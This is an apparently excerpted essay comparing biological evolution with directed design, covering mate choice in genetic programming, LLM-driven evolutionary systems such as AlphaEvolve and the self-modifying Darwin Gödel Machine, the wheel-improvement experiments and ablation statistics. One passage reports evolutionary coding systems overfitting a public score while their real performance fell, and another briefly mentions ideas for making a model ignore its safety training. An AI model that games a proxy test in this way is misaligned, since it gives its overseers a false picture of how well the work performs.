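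Averaged over the six combinations of task and mutation rate, 64 per cent of the formulas in the final population were unique under the standard method, 80 per cent with random mates and 86 per cent with preferred mates. Relaxing the requirements on the mate therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gain in diversity, and preferences accounted for the rest. The gain from preferences was statistically significant on two of the three tasks. Neither the final errors nor the success rates differed significantly between the methods. Leitão had found that mate choice performed better than the standard method on more than half of 52 tasks, but with fewer generations and a lower mutation rate.

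The offspring of a choosy parent inherit both its preference and features of the mate it preferred, a link that Fisher's runaway selection requires. Simões, Lourenço and Machado (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Mating Preferences in Genetic Programming*, looked for a runaway and did not find one. Preferences, which were represented as formulas, stayed fairly complex as long as mutation could replace a whole branch of a formula with a new one. When mutation could change only one element at a time, or when there was no mutation, preferences shrank to a single element, such as x, in almost every run. In another experiment, the researchers stopped branch mutation after 600 generations, and the preferences collapsed at about that point.

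The collapse did not seem to benefit the choosers, since those with single-element preferences rarely produced the best offspring of their generation until almost everyone had such preferences. Simões and colleagues suspect that swapping branches between parents tends to produce small formulas, and that selection on preferences was too weak to prevent this. In the model by Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee, mutation can also maintain a preference that directly reduces females' fitness, but it does so by acting on the male trait. Here it had to keep rebuilding the preference itself.

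Even without a runaway, individuals that reproduced only because a chooser picked them got steadily worse at the task, while the choosers improved. When mates were picked at random, they performed closer to the choosers' level. An inherited preference can therefore move part of a population of programs away from what its makers want, much as mate choice produces costly traits in animals, though the effect here is milder.

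With branch mutation, the method's best formulas had significantly smaller errors than the standard method's on one of the three target formulas, and the errors did not differ significantly on the other two. On a harder problem, predicting the progress of diabetes from the records of 442 patients, its error was about a tenth larger. In all four cases, its formulas were more varied and less deeply nested. Between 84 and 94 per cent of them were unique, compared with 57 to 72 per cent for the standard method. Variety helps an algorithm that relies on recombination, because joining parts of two identical parents produces nothing new.

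### Neural networks paired by attraction

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a more practical system, an evolutionary algorithm developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI. It pairs neural networks and blends their parameters, the numbers that determine what a network does. The algorithm cuts two networks of the same design at a random point, then blends them in one ratio before the cut and in the reverse ratio after it. It keeps the result if it performs better than the worst network in an archive.

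The networks in the archive compete for credit. Each test question is worth a limited amount, which the networks that answer it share, so a network gains more from a question that few others can answer. Credit determines how likely a network is to become the first parent, A. The chance that another network, B, becomes its partner depends on an attraction score:

g(A, B) = Σⱼ [cⱼ ÷ (zⱼ + ε)] × max(s(xⱼ | B) − s(xⱼ | A), 0)

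- **s(xⱼ | B)** is B's score on question j.
- **cⱼ** is the total credit available for that question.
- **zⱼ** is the sum of all the archive's scores on it, which measures how contested it is.
- **ε** is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

B's attraction score counts only the questions on which B does better than A, and a question counts for more if few networks do well on it. Suppose an archive holds three networks and the test has four questions, each worth 1. A answers questions 1 and 2, B answers 1, 2 and 3, and C answers 3 and 4. B does better than A only on question 3, which two networks can answer, so B scores 1/2. C does better than A on question 3 and also on question 4, which no other network can answer, so C scores 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. The algorithm is therefore more likely to pair A with C, even though B answers more questions.

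Abrantes and colleagues tried to combine a language model that was good at school mathematics with one that was good at finding products in a simulated web shop. They gave every merging method 1,000 evaluations and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model alone | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping model alone | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
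| Full method | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Without the variable cut | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Standard evolutionary algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |

Removing attraction lowered the average by less than half a point. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points with attraction and 1.1 without it. These figures do not support Abrantes and colleagues' claim that attraction plays a crucial role.

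The researchers have better evidence from networks that recognise handwritten digits. Attraction made little difference when the networks started with random parameters. It improved accuracy throughout when one starting network had been trained on the digits 0 to 4 and the other on 5 to 9. We would expect this if attraction works by bringing complementary skills together, but the two language models also had complementary skills. The researchers also merged image generators and slightly outperformed an earlier merging method, but they report no test of the image generators without attraction.

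Networks have no gametes, so this is not sexual selection on Shuker and Kvarnemo's definition. But it is more than recombination, because the candidates compete to be partners and the losers leave fewer descendants. Choosing a partner for complementary strengths can still count as mate choice, since biologists use that term when animals prefer mates whose genes complement their own, as some seem to do.

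Mating preferences cannot evolve in this system. The researchers wrote one fixed rule for every network, and it measures attractiveness by the same test answers that decide which networks stay in the archive. A peahen can prefer a tail that does nothing for survival, but this rule can favour a network only for how well it answers questions. The rule is more like a zoo's breeding plan than courtship, and it gives ornaments that hinder survival no way to spread. Leitão's programs are closer to animals in this respect, because each inherits its own preference, which need not relate to the task.

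Abrantes and colleagues speculate about another parallel with biology, which they have not tested. Two networks can be merged successfully only if their parameters are similar enough, so a network that drifts too far from the others would leave no viable offspring and would die out. This might keep populations compatible without anyone planning it, or divide them into groups that merge only among themselves, like species.

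Machine evolution can include mate choice, but engineers usually leave it out. This evidence suggests that omitting it reduces diversity somewhat but doesn't reduce performance much.

### Language models as a source of mutations

The other modification replaces random mutation with changes written by a language model. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe such a system at Google DeepMind. People supply a starting program and code that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then draws a parent and several other successful programs from a database and shows them and their scores to a language model. The model writes a change to the parent, and the system runs and scores the new program, adding it to the database if it is promising. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that mimics natural selection, in which the language model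 introduces variation and the scoring code serves as the fitness function.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, derived from an algorithm that Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres. It sped up an operation used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models wrote the changes, so they helped to speed up the training of their own model family.

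Novikov and colleagues tested whether the evolutionary part mattered by giving the language model the same starting program every time. It could still suggest improvements, but no suggestion could build on an earlier one. This version did significantly worse on both tasks, matrix multiplication and sphere packing. The full system had produced its matrix multiplication program through 15 successive changes. Using only a small language model also made the results worse, so both the quality of the proposals and their accumulation contributed.

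Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its own performance, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the agents could change only their tools and working methods. For instance, they developed more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a problem before choosing one.

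The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On the full version of Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compared the complete system with three reduced versions of it on a smaller set of Polyglot tasks.

| Version | How it chooses parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
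|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | None | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed modifier | From the archive, but the original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Complete system | From the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version without an archive bears most directly on the objection from design. Each agent in it has one working successor, better or worse, so selection only discards agents that can no longer edit code, much as in the chains of storytellers that Nettle describes. A capable language model still tries to improve the agent with each change, but these changes raised the SWE-bench score by only 3 points and did not raise the Polyglot score. When the system built on the best agent so far, the SWE-bench gain was almost 20 points, and with the whole archive it was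 30. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore depended on selection, even though none of the changes was random.

That result may not last. The language model dates from 2024, and a better one would presumably make fewer bad changes, so selection would matter less. Chance is unlikely to explain the size of the gaps, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

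The archive also helped the system cross valleys in the fitness landscape. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and the greedy version would not have built on them. The complete system built on them without an engineer's foresight, because every archived agent has some chance of reproducing.

Its designers decided how it picks parents and how it turns performance records into instructions for a change. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces modifications. The successor keeps the archive, and its experiments again include a version without one to test what the population contributes. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open counterpart to AlphaEvolve that keeps several partly separate populations (islands). It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

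### Guided against random mutation

None of these experiments compares the language model with random mutation. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) makes the cleanest comparison, using a system that searches for formulas to fit data. It replaced the language model's changes with the random branch replacement of ordinary genetic programming and kept the evolutionary loop. Over five runs on two datasets about oscillating systems, the language model produced more accurate formulas, both on data similar to those used for fitting and on data outside that range. The test is small, but the advantage is what we would expect if the objection from design is right.

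Random mutation did surprisingly well in a search for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect information by spreading it over many unreliable quantum bits. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares search methods by the total number of protected bits in their best codes. The language model's codes held 704 after 213,000 evaluations. A genetic algorithm, which made random changes to the same kind of construction, reached 1,037 after 14,000. Random sampling without inheritance reached only about 299, so random mutation was far more effective when combined with selection than guessing was.

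But a code can be judged by how many errors it takes to corrupt its information undetected, as well as by how many bits it protects. Some of the language model's codes withstood errors better than any the genetic algorithm found. The genetic algorithm had received no feedback on this, so selection could not favour such codes. The unequal budgets and a flaw in the language model's own scoring also make it impossible to declare an overall winner. At most, the result refutes the idea that guided mutation is better by every criterion.

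Even a comparison with equal numbers of evaluations can mislead, because a language model uses much more computation to propose a change than random mutation does. Suppose a model's changes succeed once in 20 attempts and random changes once in 10,000. The model is the better choice unless each of its attempts, including the test, takes more than 500 times as much computation. Random mutation could be the better choice when tests take little computation and random changes often work. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) points out that the computation required has led designers to shrink populations to dozens or low hundreds of candidates. Guided mutation thus indirectly changes selection, because there are fewer variants to select from.

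It also reduces variety in another way. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that language models seem to push programs towards particular structures, and that designers have added measures to preserve diversity ever since they began using models for mutation. This push is a transmission bias of the kind Nettle describes in songs. It can help when the favoured structures are good, but it makes the search less likely to find a solution that the model is unlikely to write. Random mutation is also biased, but not towards what programmers usually write.

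### What is left for selection

A good enough language model might write the best program without any evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests a similar idea on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each result. The simplest method samples many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Sakana AI, on four of the nine problems. Another method, which bases new attempts on earlier ones but lacks ShinkaEvolve's elaborate machinery, did so on six.

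Independent sampling still involves selection, because someone tests the programs and keeps the best. It lacks inheritance, so by Lewontin's conditions the programs do not evolve. Its success on four problems suggests that a model's training can sometimes replace many generations of evolution. The better result for the other method suggests that inheritance still helps, though complicated ways of managing a population may not.

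Such rankings change easily. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, varying the number and length of separate runs. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. On another, the usual run length was well above the best one, and dividing the same budget among more, shorter runs would have worked better. A comparison at one budget is therefore weak evidence of whether evolution helps in general.

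Records of the search reveal more than final scores do. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 rounds each, by four evolutionary systems with five language models, on mathematical problems and programming contests. The best program at the end of a run was typically only six steps from the starting program on the mathematical problems, and only four in the contests. Most of the other programs were on branches that died out.

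The searches look thoroughly Darwinian in having a population, inheritance and many failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine also failed often, as only 51 per cent of the agents it generated could still edit code properly. A language model is probably more likely to make a given change where it helps, because it is given the task and the scores. But Merlin's definition of directed mutation also requires helpful changes to outnumber the rest, and often they won't. The model's changes then count as chance mutations, like those that improve antibodies. Yet the model succeeds far more often than random editing would, since most random edits would stop a program from running. Merlin's line between directed and chance mutation doesn't capture this difference in degree.

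In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the language models added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, usually within the previous few rounds. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. An engineer who remembered the earlier attempts would waste less effort. Harris's model is based on the assumption that a lineage practically never returns to an earlier program, but in these runs individual lines often came back.

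Luck also affected which programs set records. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, and the new programs typically scored 76 per cent as high as the original. A record-setting program is therefore often an unusually good draw from the range of possible answers, and selection preserves it. The prompt, which contains the earlier successes, accounts for much of the rest of its success.

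Some of the later progress was possible without evolution or a language model. The researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted the numbers in them with a standard optimisation method, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result equalled or beat the best score of the whole run. Adjusting numbers was also the most common type of change the language models made, though not the most productive.

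More ambitious changes raised the score more often. The odds that a change raised the score were 1.55 times as high if it altered the program's overall design, 1.61 times as high if it improved efficiency and 3.58 times as high if it brought in an outside software library. The last figure is the least reliable, because it comes from only 104 changes and the automatic labelling was poor for that category. Altering a program's overall design is a large change, so this pattern is the reverse of the one Fisher expected from blind changes. It supports the view that the argument for slow, gradual change does not apply to designed machines.

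The programming contests also show that a trait can be selected without being useful. The systems had access only to a public score, while a private set of tests measured how well the programs worked on new cases. Two of the four systems produced programs that were overfitted (too closely tailored to the public tests) on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve, another of the systems, gained 1,606 on the same problem. Programs were selected to reproduce by a fixed test, without mate choice, and that was enough to favour features that made some of them worse at the job.

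## Experiments on people improving a device they do not understand

The objection from design is most convincing if designers know why their changes work. Engineers can want an improvement without knowing which change will bring it. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster as each student passed results on to the next, but the students' understanding of how the wheel worked did not improve.

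The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each, and it rolled on its thin axle along two sloping rails. Each weight could sit at any of 12 positions, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Two properties determine how fast the wheel descends:

- **Moment of inertia** is a measure of how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. Each weight contributes its mass times the square of its distance from the centre, so a weight at the outermost position (37.3 cm) contributes about 33 times as much as one at the innermost (6.5 cm). Wheels with their weights near the centre speed up more easily.
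- **The position of the centre of mass** matters most at the start. If the wheel is heavier at the top and on the side facing down the track, that side falls and helps to turn it.

The two conflict, because moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also raises its moment of inertia. The best arrangements keep most weights close in and move out only the top one, or the top one and the one facing down the track.

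The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. On their last attempt, the first students averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for a metre, and the fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the improvement from the first students to the fifth was more than 70 per cent of the improvement possible.

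To test understanding, the experimenters showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. Half of the pairs differed in moment of inertia and half in centre of mass. Someone guessing at random would get 3.3 right on average. The first students averaged 4.6 and the fifth students 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory of what makes the wheel faster and passed it on. Speeds rose at much the same rate as in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received correct information about inertia, 17 about the centre of mass, 6 about both and 18 about neither. Those who received correct information about only one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They then did better on test questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. Students without a theory who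 happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge, so inherited theories probably caused the gap by narrowing what students tried.

Selection could not act among students, as in the storytelling chains that Nettle describes, but each student could select among their own attempts. Students usually kept the wheel's centre of mass in the middle or moved it in the helpful direction, so their changes were not blind, and this probably sped up the search.

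### Whether understanding grows with speed

A team in Lyon that included François Osiurak noticed a possible flaw in the test, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. "No difference" was never the right answer, but students who expected the three answers to be equally common might have picked it about a third of the time. They could then have scored at most about 6.7 out of 10, however well they understood the wheel, and the test could have missed real learning.

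The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. Osiurak and colleagues attribute this to technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, which need not involve words. A later experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, gave participants only partial or degraded information about earlier attempts. The device still improved, understanding again increased, and the solutions became more alike over the generations. This suggests that people were working out good designs from poor information, not just copying earlier ones.

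Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. Wheels got faster again. Scores on the paired-wheel test were unrelated to wheel speed, but the quality of participants' written theories was correlated with it and rose over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. However, everyone after the first participant in each chain could read a predecessor's theory, so some of the improvement in theories may have been copying. It is also unclear whether good theories led to fast wheels or fast wheels gave people better material for theories.

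Part of the disagreement is over what "technical reasoning" means. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, complains that Osiurak and colleagues do not make clear whether it is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about physical things. Technical reasoning is also hard to distinguish from simple association. A student who has noticed that wheels with their weights close to the center tend to be faster can answer half of the test questions without knowing why those wheels are faster.

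Understanding may therefore grow as a device improves, but none of these experiments shows that the improvement depends on it. To show that, an experimenter would have to prevent people from understanding the wheel and see whether it stopped improving. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, selectively copying successful solutions is enough for improvement. This does not mean the students knew nothing. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, a critic named Morin objects that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". Boyd still thinks the evidence favours cultural accumulation over individual intelligence.

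### Bow makers

Students who spend twenty minutes with an odd wheel might understand it less well than craftsmen understand the tools they depend on. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study of the Hadza, a people of north-central Tanzania who hunt with bows. The anthropologists Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. Interviewers asked them how small modifications would affect an arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. For example, they asked whether a stronger pull would make the arrow faster, slower or neither, and asked the same about a larger gap between the string and the bow.

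The researchers compared the bow makers' answers with the results of engineering research. The men understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men did no better than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Yet the bows work well enough to provide most of the meat the Hadza eat.

This is good evidence that people can reproduce a complex device with only partial knowledge of how it works. It is weaker evidence about how the bow came to be so good, because its inventors may have known reasons for the design that later makers forgot while continuing to copy it.

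### Intention, prediction and understanding

The wheel and the bow separate three things that the phrase "deliberate design" runs together:

- **Intention** is trying to make the device better. All the students had it, and their pay depended on their results.
- **Prediction** is being able to tell, before testing a change, whether it is likely to help. The students and the bow makers could do this to some extent.
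- **Understanding** is knowing why a change helps. Few students had a full explanation of the wheel, even after building five of them.

Directed variation depends on prediction, and intention alone is not enough. A student who follows a reliable rule of thumb can produce directed variation without knowing why the rule works.

Understanding is most valuable when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point about people who learn a technique without its rationale and then run out of the usual materials. Similarly, if the wheel's track sloped to the left instead of the right, the rule "move the top and right weights outwards" would make the wheel turn the wrong way. Someone who knew that the falling weight has to pull the wheel down the track would move the left weight instead.

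The distinction also limits the force of the objection from design against gradual change. Designers usually need understanding to foresee the results of a large change. Those who have only a rule of thumb, however good their intentions, are safest making small changes to designs where the rule has already worked.

### How blind is blind variation?

The same distinction is central to much of the dispute over Donald Campbell's theory of creativity. In 1960 Campbell applied his idea of blind variation and selective retention to creative thought. He argued that people try out ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keep the ones that do. Critics objected that thinkers do not guess at random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, replies that Campbell never said they did. Simonton, the theory's most prolific defender among psychologists,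 had once equated "blind" with "random" and now regards that as a mistake. Campbell gave no exact definition of "blind", and later tried to replace it with "unjustified".

*Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* distinguishes unjustified guesses from undirected ones. A guess is unjustified if the person making it has no adequate grounds for thinking it will work. It is undirected if its chance of being made does not depend on whether it would help, as with mutations. Many of the students' arrangements were probably unjustified, but they were not undirected. Campbell can therefore be right that people must try things to find out what works, while the critics are right that people's guesses are better than chance.

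Simonton treats the matter as one of degree and defines the sightedness of an idea, the opposite of blindness, as

s = p × u × v

Here p is the initial probability that the person comes up with the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. All three range from 0 to 1. Suppose an idea comes to mind readily (p = 0.8) and turns out to be very useful (u = 0.9). Its sightedness is 0.36 if the person had only a hunch that it would work (v = 0.5) and 0.72 if the person knew for certain (v = 1).

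Of these quantities, v is closest to prediction. Oddly, though, a design that takes a week of calculation counts as almost entirely blind under the formula because its initial probability is very low, even if the engineer ends up certain that it will work. This makes v the better guide to whether variation is directed.

*Foresight in cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, 2007) answers critics who say that human foresight makes a Darwinian account of culture impossible. Mesoudi argues that they confuse foresight with clairvoyance, which is never wrong. If designers always foresaw correctly, every new variant would succeed and selection would have no effect. But designers are often wrong. Thomas Edison, for example, meant his phonograph of 1877 mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music, which became its main function.

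But Edison correctly predicted that the phonograph would record and replay sound, even though he was wrong about how people would use it. Foresight can be good at one level and poor at another, and selection matters most where foresight is poor. An engineer may predict accurately how a component will perform and still have little idea whether the product will sell.

In later work, Mesoudi gives directed variation a larger role. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) simulates people who each copy a trait from someone in the previous round and then modify it. Selection means copying the person with the highest trait value, and biased transformation means modifying the trait upwards more often than downwards. Either can produce the same trend, as in Nettle's simulated songs.

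Population size can help show whether selection or a bias toward helpful changes is driving improvement. If everyone copies the best person and then makes random changes with a standard deviation of 1, the average rises by about 1.5 points per round with 10 people and 2.5 with 100, because a larger group is more likely to include an unusually lucky change. If people copy at random and only bias drives improvement, the average rises at the same rate in a group of any size. Faster progress in larger groups is therefore a sign of selection, though in real life a larger group may also contain more skilled designers.

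In *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021), Mesoudi rejected both the view that directed variation rules out cultural evolution and the view that cultural variation is blind. This fits the wheel experiments, in which people made better-than-random changes but still had to test them.

### From the wheel to professional engineering

The wheel task suits trial and error better than most engineering, where a random design does not work at all. Each chain had 25 attempts. Someone who picked 25 arrangements at random and kept the fastest would on average beat 96 per cent of all possible arrangements.

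In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) accepts a related limit, distinguishing between optimising a device that relies on a fixed set of physical effects and putting new effects to use. Optimisation may need little insight. Over several centuries, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to f-shapes, which doubled the efficiency with which air resonance produces sound. The pace of this change was consistent with copying errors by makers and a preference for louder instruments. But optimisation eventually runs out of improvements, as the wheel chains would have done at 154 metres per hour. Putting a new effect to use is harder, because it often brings no benefit until someone has combined it with others. For example, the springiness of wood is useless for hunting without a string and an arrow. Derex thinks such steps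 probably require causal reasoning and the pursuit of long-term goals.

The experiment gave the students no opportunity for steps like these. For example, they could move the weights but not alter the axle. An engineer could have calculated before building anything that doubling the axle's thickness would roughly halve the descent time of a balanced wheel. Five students in a row cut it by about 15 per cent. Högberg and colleagues remark that an experiment cannot test for invention if it leaves no room for it. Their participants chose arrangements on a computer screen, and many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them.

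Professional engineers also have years of training, simulations, colleagues and time. In the original experiment, students with a background in physics or engineering understood the wheel no better than the other students, but the experimenters deliberately chose an unfamiliar device and allowed only five attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence about specialists working on machines they know well.

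In some ways, though, the students had an easier task than professional designers. They had four settings to adjust and learned the result of each attempt within half a minute. A commercial product may have thousands of interacting parts, and its faults may take months to appear, so an expert's predictions could fail more often than a student's. Measuring how often experts' predictions come true requires records of real design work, such as the success rate of changes in AI research.

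## What records of AI designs show about directed change

The Transformer, a 2017 neural network design that underlies most current language models, provides a record of directed change. Researchers have proposed many changes to it, usually with test results that support them, and others can rebuild and retest these changes.

### How often proposed changes work

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 modified Transformers in a single codebase. They used the same training settings for nearly all of them and compared them on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mainly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes first developed in the same codebase.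 To check for mistakes, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. All six who replied approved it.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 other changes, larger models and an average score over 12 standard tests. They first trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to see how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. At 1.2 billion parameters, six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the unmodified model, six scored more than two below it, and seven made no clear difference. With 19 comparisons, some changes will look good by luck alone. After a statistical correction for this, two improvements and five deteriorations remained. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of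 the two improvements broke down in all three attempts.

Almost every change came with a published claim that it improved on the standard design. Researchers rarely publish ideas that fail in their own tests, so the success rate across everything they try is presumably lower. However, Zhao and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which puts any change that needs different settings at a disadvantage. They also chose the 19 changes to cover the main types rather than at random, and some that failed may have worked well in their original setting.

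The best change raised the average score by 0.9 points, and the worst lowered it by 16. Mutations in well-adapted organisms are similarly lopsided, because such organisms have far more ways to get worse than to get better. Small tests were still informative, since all seven promising changes that Zhao and colleagues managed to train at 3 billion parameters also beat the unmodified model at that size, although their ranking changed.

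Researchers can test a change without being able to predict its result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 specialists in language processing, five for each topic, descriptions of two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had scored higher. Across 45 such pairs, the majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. Even the best specialist on each topic, picked after the results were known, was right only 60 per cent of the time.

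The specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair, and both ideas had been good enough to appear in a research paper. Choosing between two plausible ideas is much harder than telling a plausible one from a hopeless one. The result therefore suggests that expertise helps researchers identify plausible ideas, but that even experts have to run the experiment to find out which works better. It doesn't mean that researchers' proposals are as blind as mutations.

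Better prediction seems possible, though. Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a tool for looking up older papers. It chose correctly on 64.4 per cent of the same 45 pairs and on 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. Its lead over the specialists' majority vote was only seven pairs, which could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the result on the larger set. Without the extra training, the model did little better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with much smaller models. If such forecasts guide which ideas researchers try, variation in AI designs will become more directed.

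### What happens when researchers remove a part

Ablation experiments provide a different kind of record. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one component of a model and measure how its performance changes. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) compares 935 ablations from 161 publications with mutations in living things. The main analysis covers the 568 ablations that removed a component completely, which resemble experiments that disable a gene.

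| System | Harmful | Neutral | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, component removed | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| Bacteriophage φ6 (a virus of bacteria) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Yeast | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Fruit fly | 52% | 45% | 3% |
| *Chlamydomonas* (a green alga) | 45% | 50% | 5% |

Spiro estimates that 1 to 6 per cent of mutations are helpful across the organisms compared. The effects of design changes in AI have a similar spread to those of mutations in organisms, with many small effects and a long tail of severe harm. Spiro concludes that the fitness landscape determines this pattern, regardless of what does the searching. On this reading, AI researchers act as a "sighted mutagen", which finds improvements more often than blind mutation does but leaves the overall pattern of effects unchanged.

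Removing a part from a finished model doesn't sample the changes designers propose, because someone had already chosen to include that part. If the model improves without it, the designers' addition was doing harm. A team whose every addition worked would see no helpful removals, so a high share of them is evidence of poor foresight, the opposite of what Spiro takes it to be. The removal figures mean that 68 per cent of the parts tested were helping, 19 per cent made no difference and 13 per cent were doing harm. This is a kind of success rate, but only for parts that had survived into a published model.

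The 13 per cent figure is also doubtful. Spiro gathered 140 ablations by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795. None of the hand-collected cases was helpful, compared with 15.3 per cent of the model-extracted ones. Spiro attributes the gap to substitutions, which appear only in the model-extracted set. But the 13 per cent figure covers only removals. If the 568 removals include all 140 hand-collected cases, about 17 per cent of the model-extracted removals must have been helpful. At that rate, we would expect about 24 helpful cases in the hand-collected set, which had none.

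Landmark papers, which supplied the hand-collected cases, may report cleaner results, or the language model may have misread some tables. When Wen and colleagues had people check data that a language model had extracted from research papers, the most common error was getting a measure the wrong way round, for instance treating a higher error score as better. That mistake would turn a harmful removal into a helpful one. Nobody has shown that this happened in Spiro's data, but a few dozen such errors would be enough to explain the whole difference from biology.

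The biological side of the comparison has problems too. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the eight organisms. For the other six, Spiro generated artificial samples from published summary figures, so the close match in shape is partly a match with curves that Spiro chose. Spiro also describes one fitted measure of shape, 0.65 for AI, as within the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, although it is above that range. For an *E. coli* enzyme, Spiro cites Bank, Hietpas and colleagues (2014), *A Systematic Survey of an Intragenic Epistatic Landscape*, which is about a yeast protein.

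The share of helpful mutations in nature can be higher than 6 per cent. Spiro's source for the alga is Böndel, Kraemer and colleagues (2019), *Inferring the distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They crossed algae that had accumulated mutations with their unmutated ancestor and measured how fast the offspring grew. Of the mutations that changed fitness by more than 1 per cent, about one in six increased it. If we also leave out the neutral cases in Spiro's data, 13 of 81 removals were helpful, which is about the same share.

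In a follow-up with another strain, *The distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, Böndel, Samuels and colleagues (2022) let mixed populations compete for about 60 generations and tracked 254 mutations. About as many were helpful as harmful. Studies of genetic variation within populations usually find that at most a few per cent are helpful, and the researchers suggest that the simple laboratory environment explains the difference. The share of helpful changes therefore depends heavily on how well the organism already suits its environment, and a higher share in AI need not result from design.

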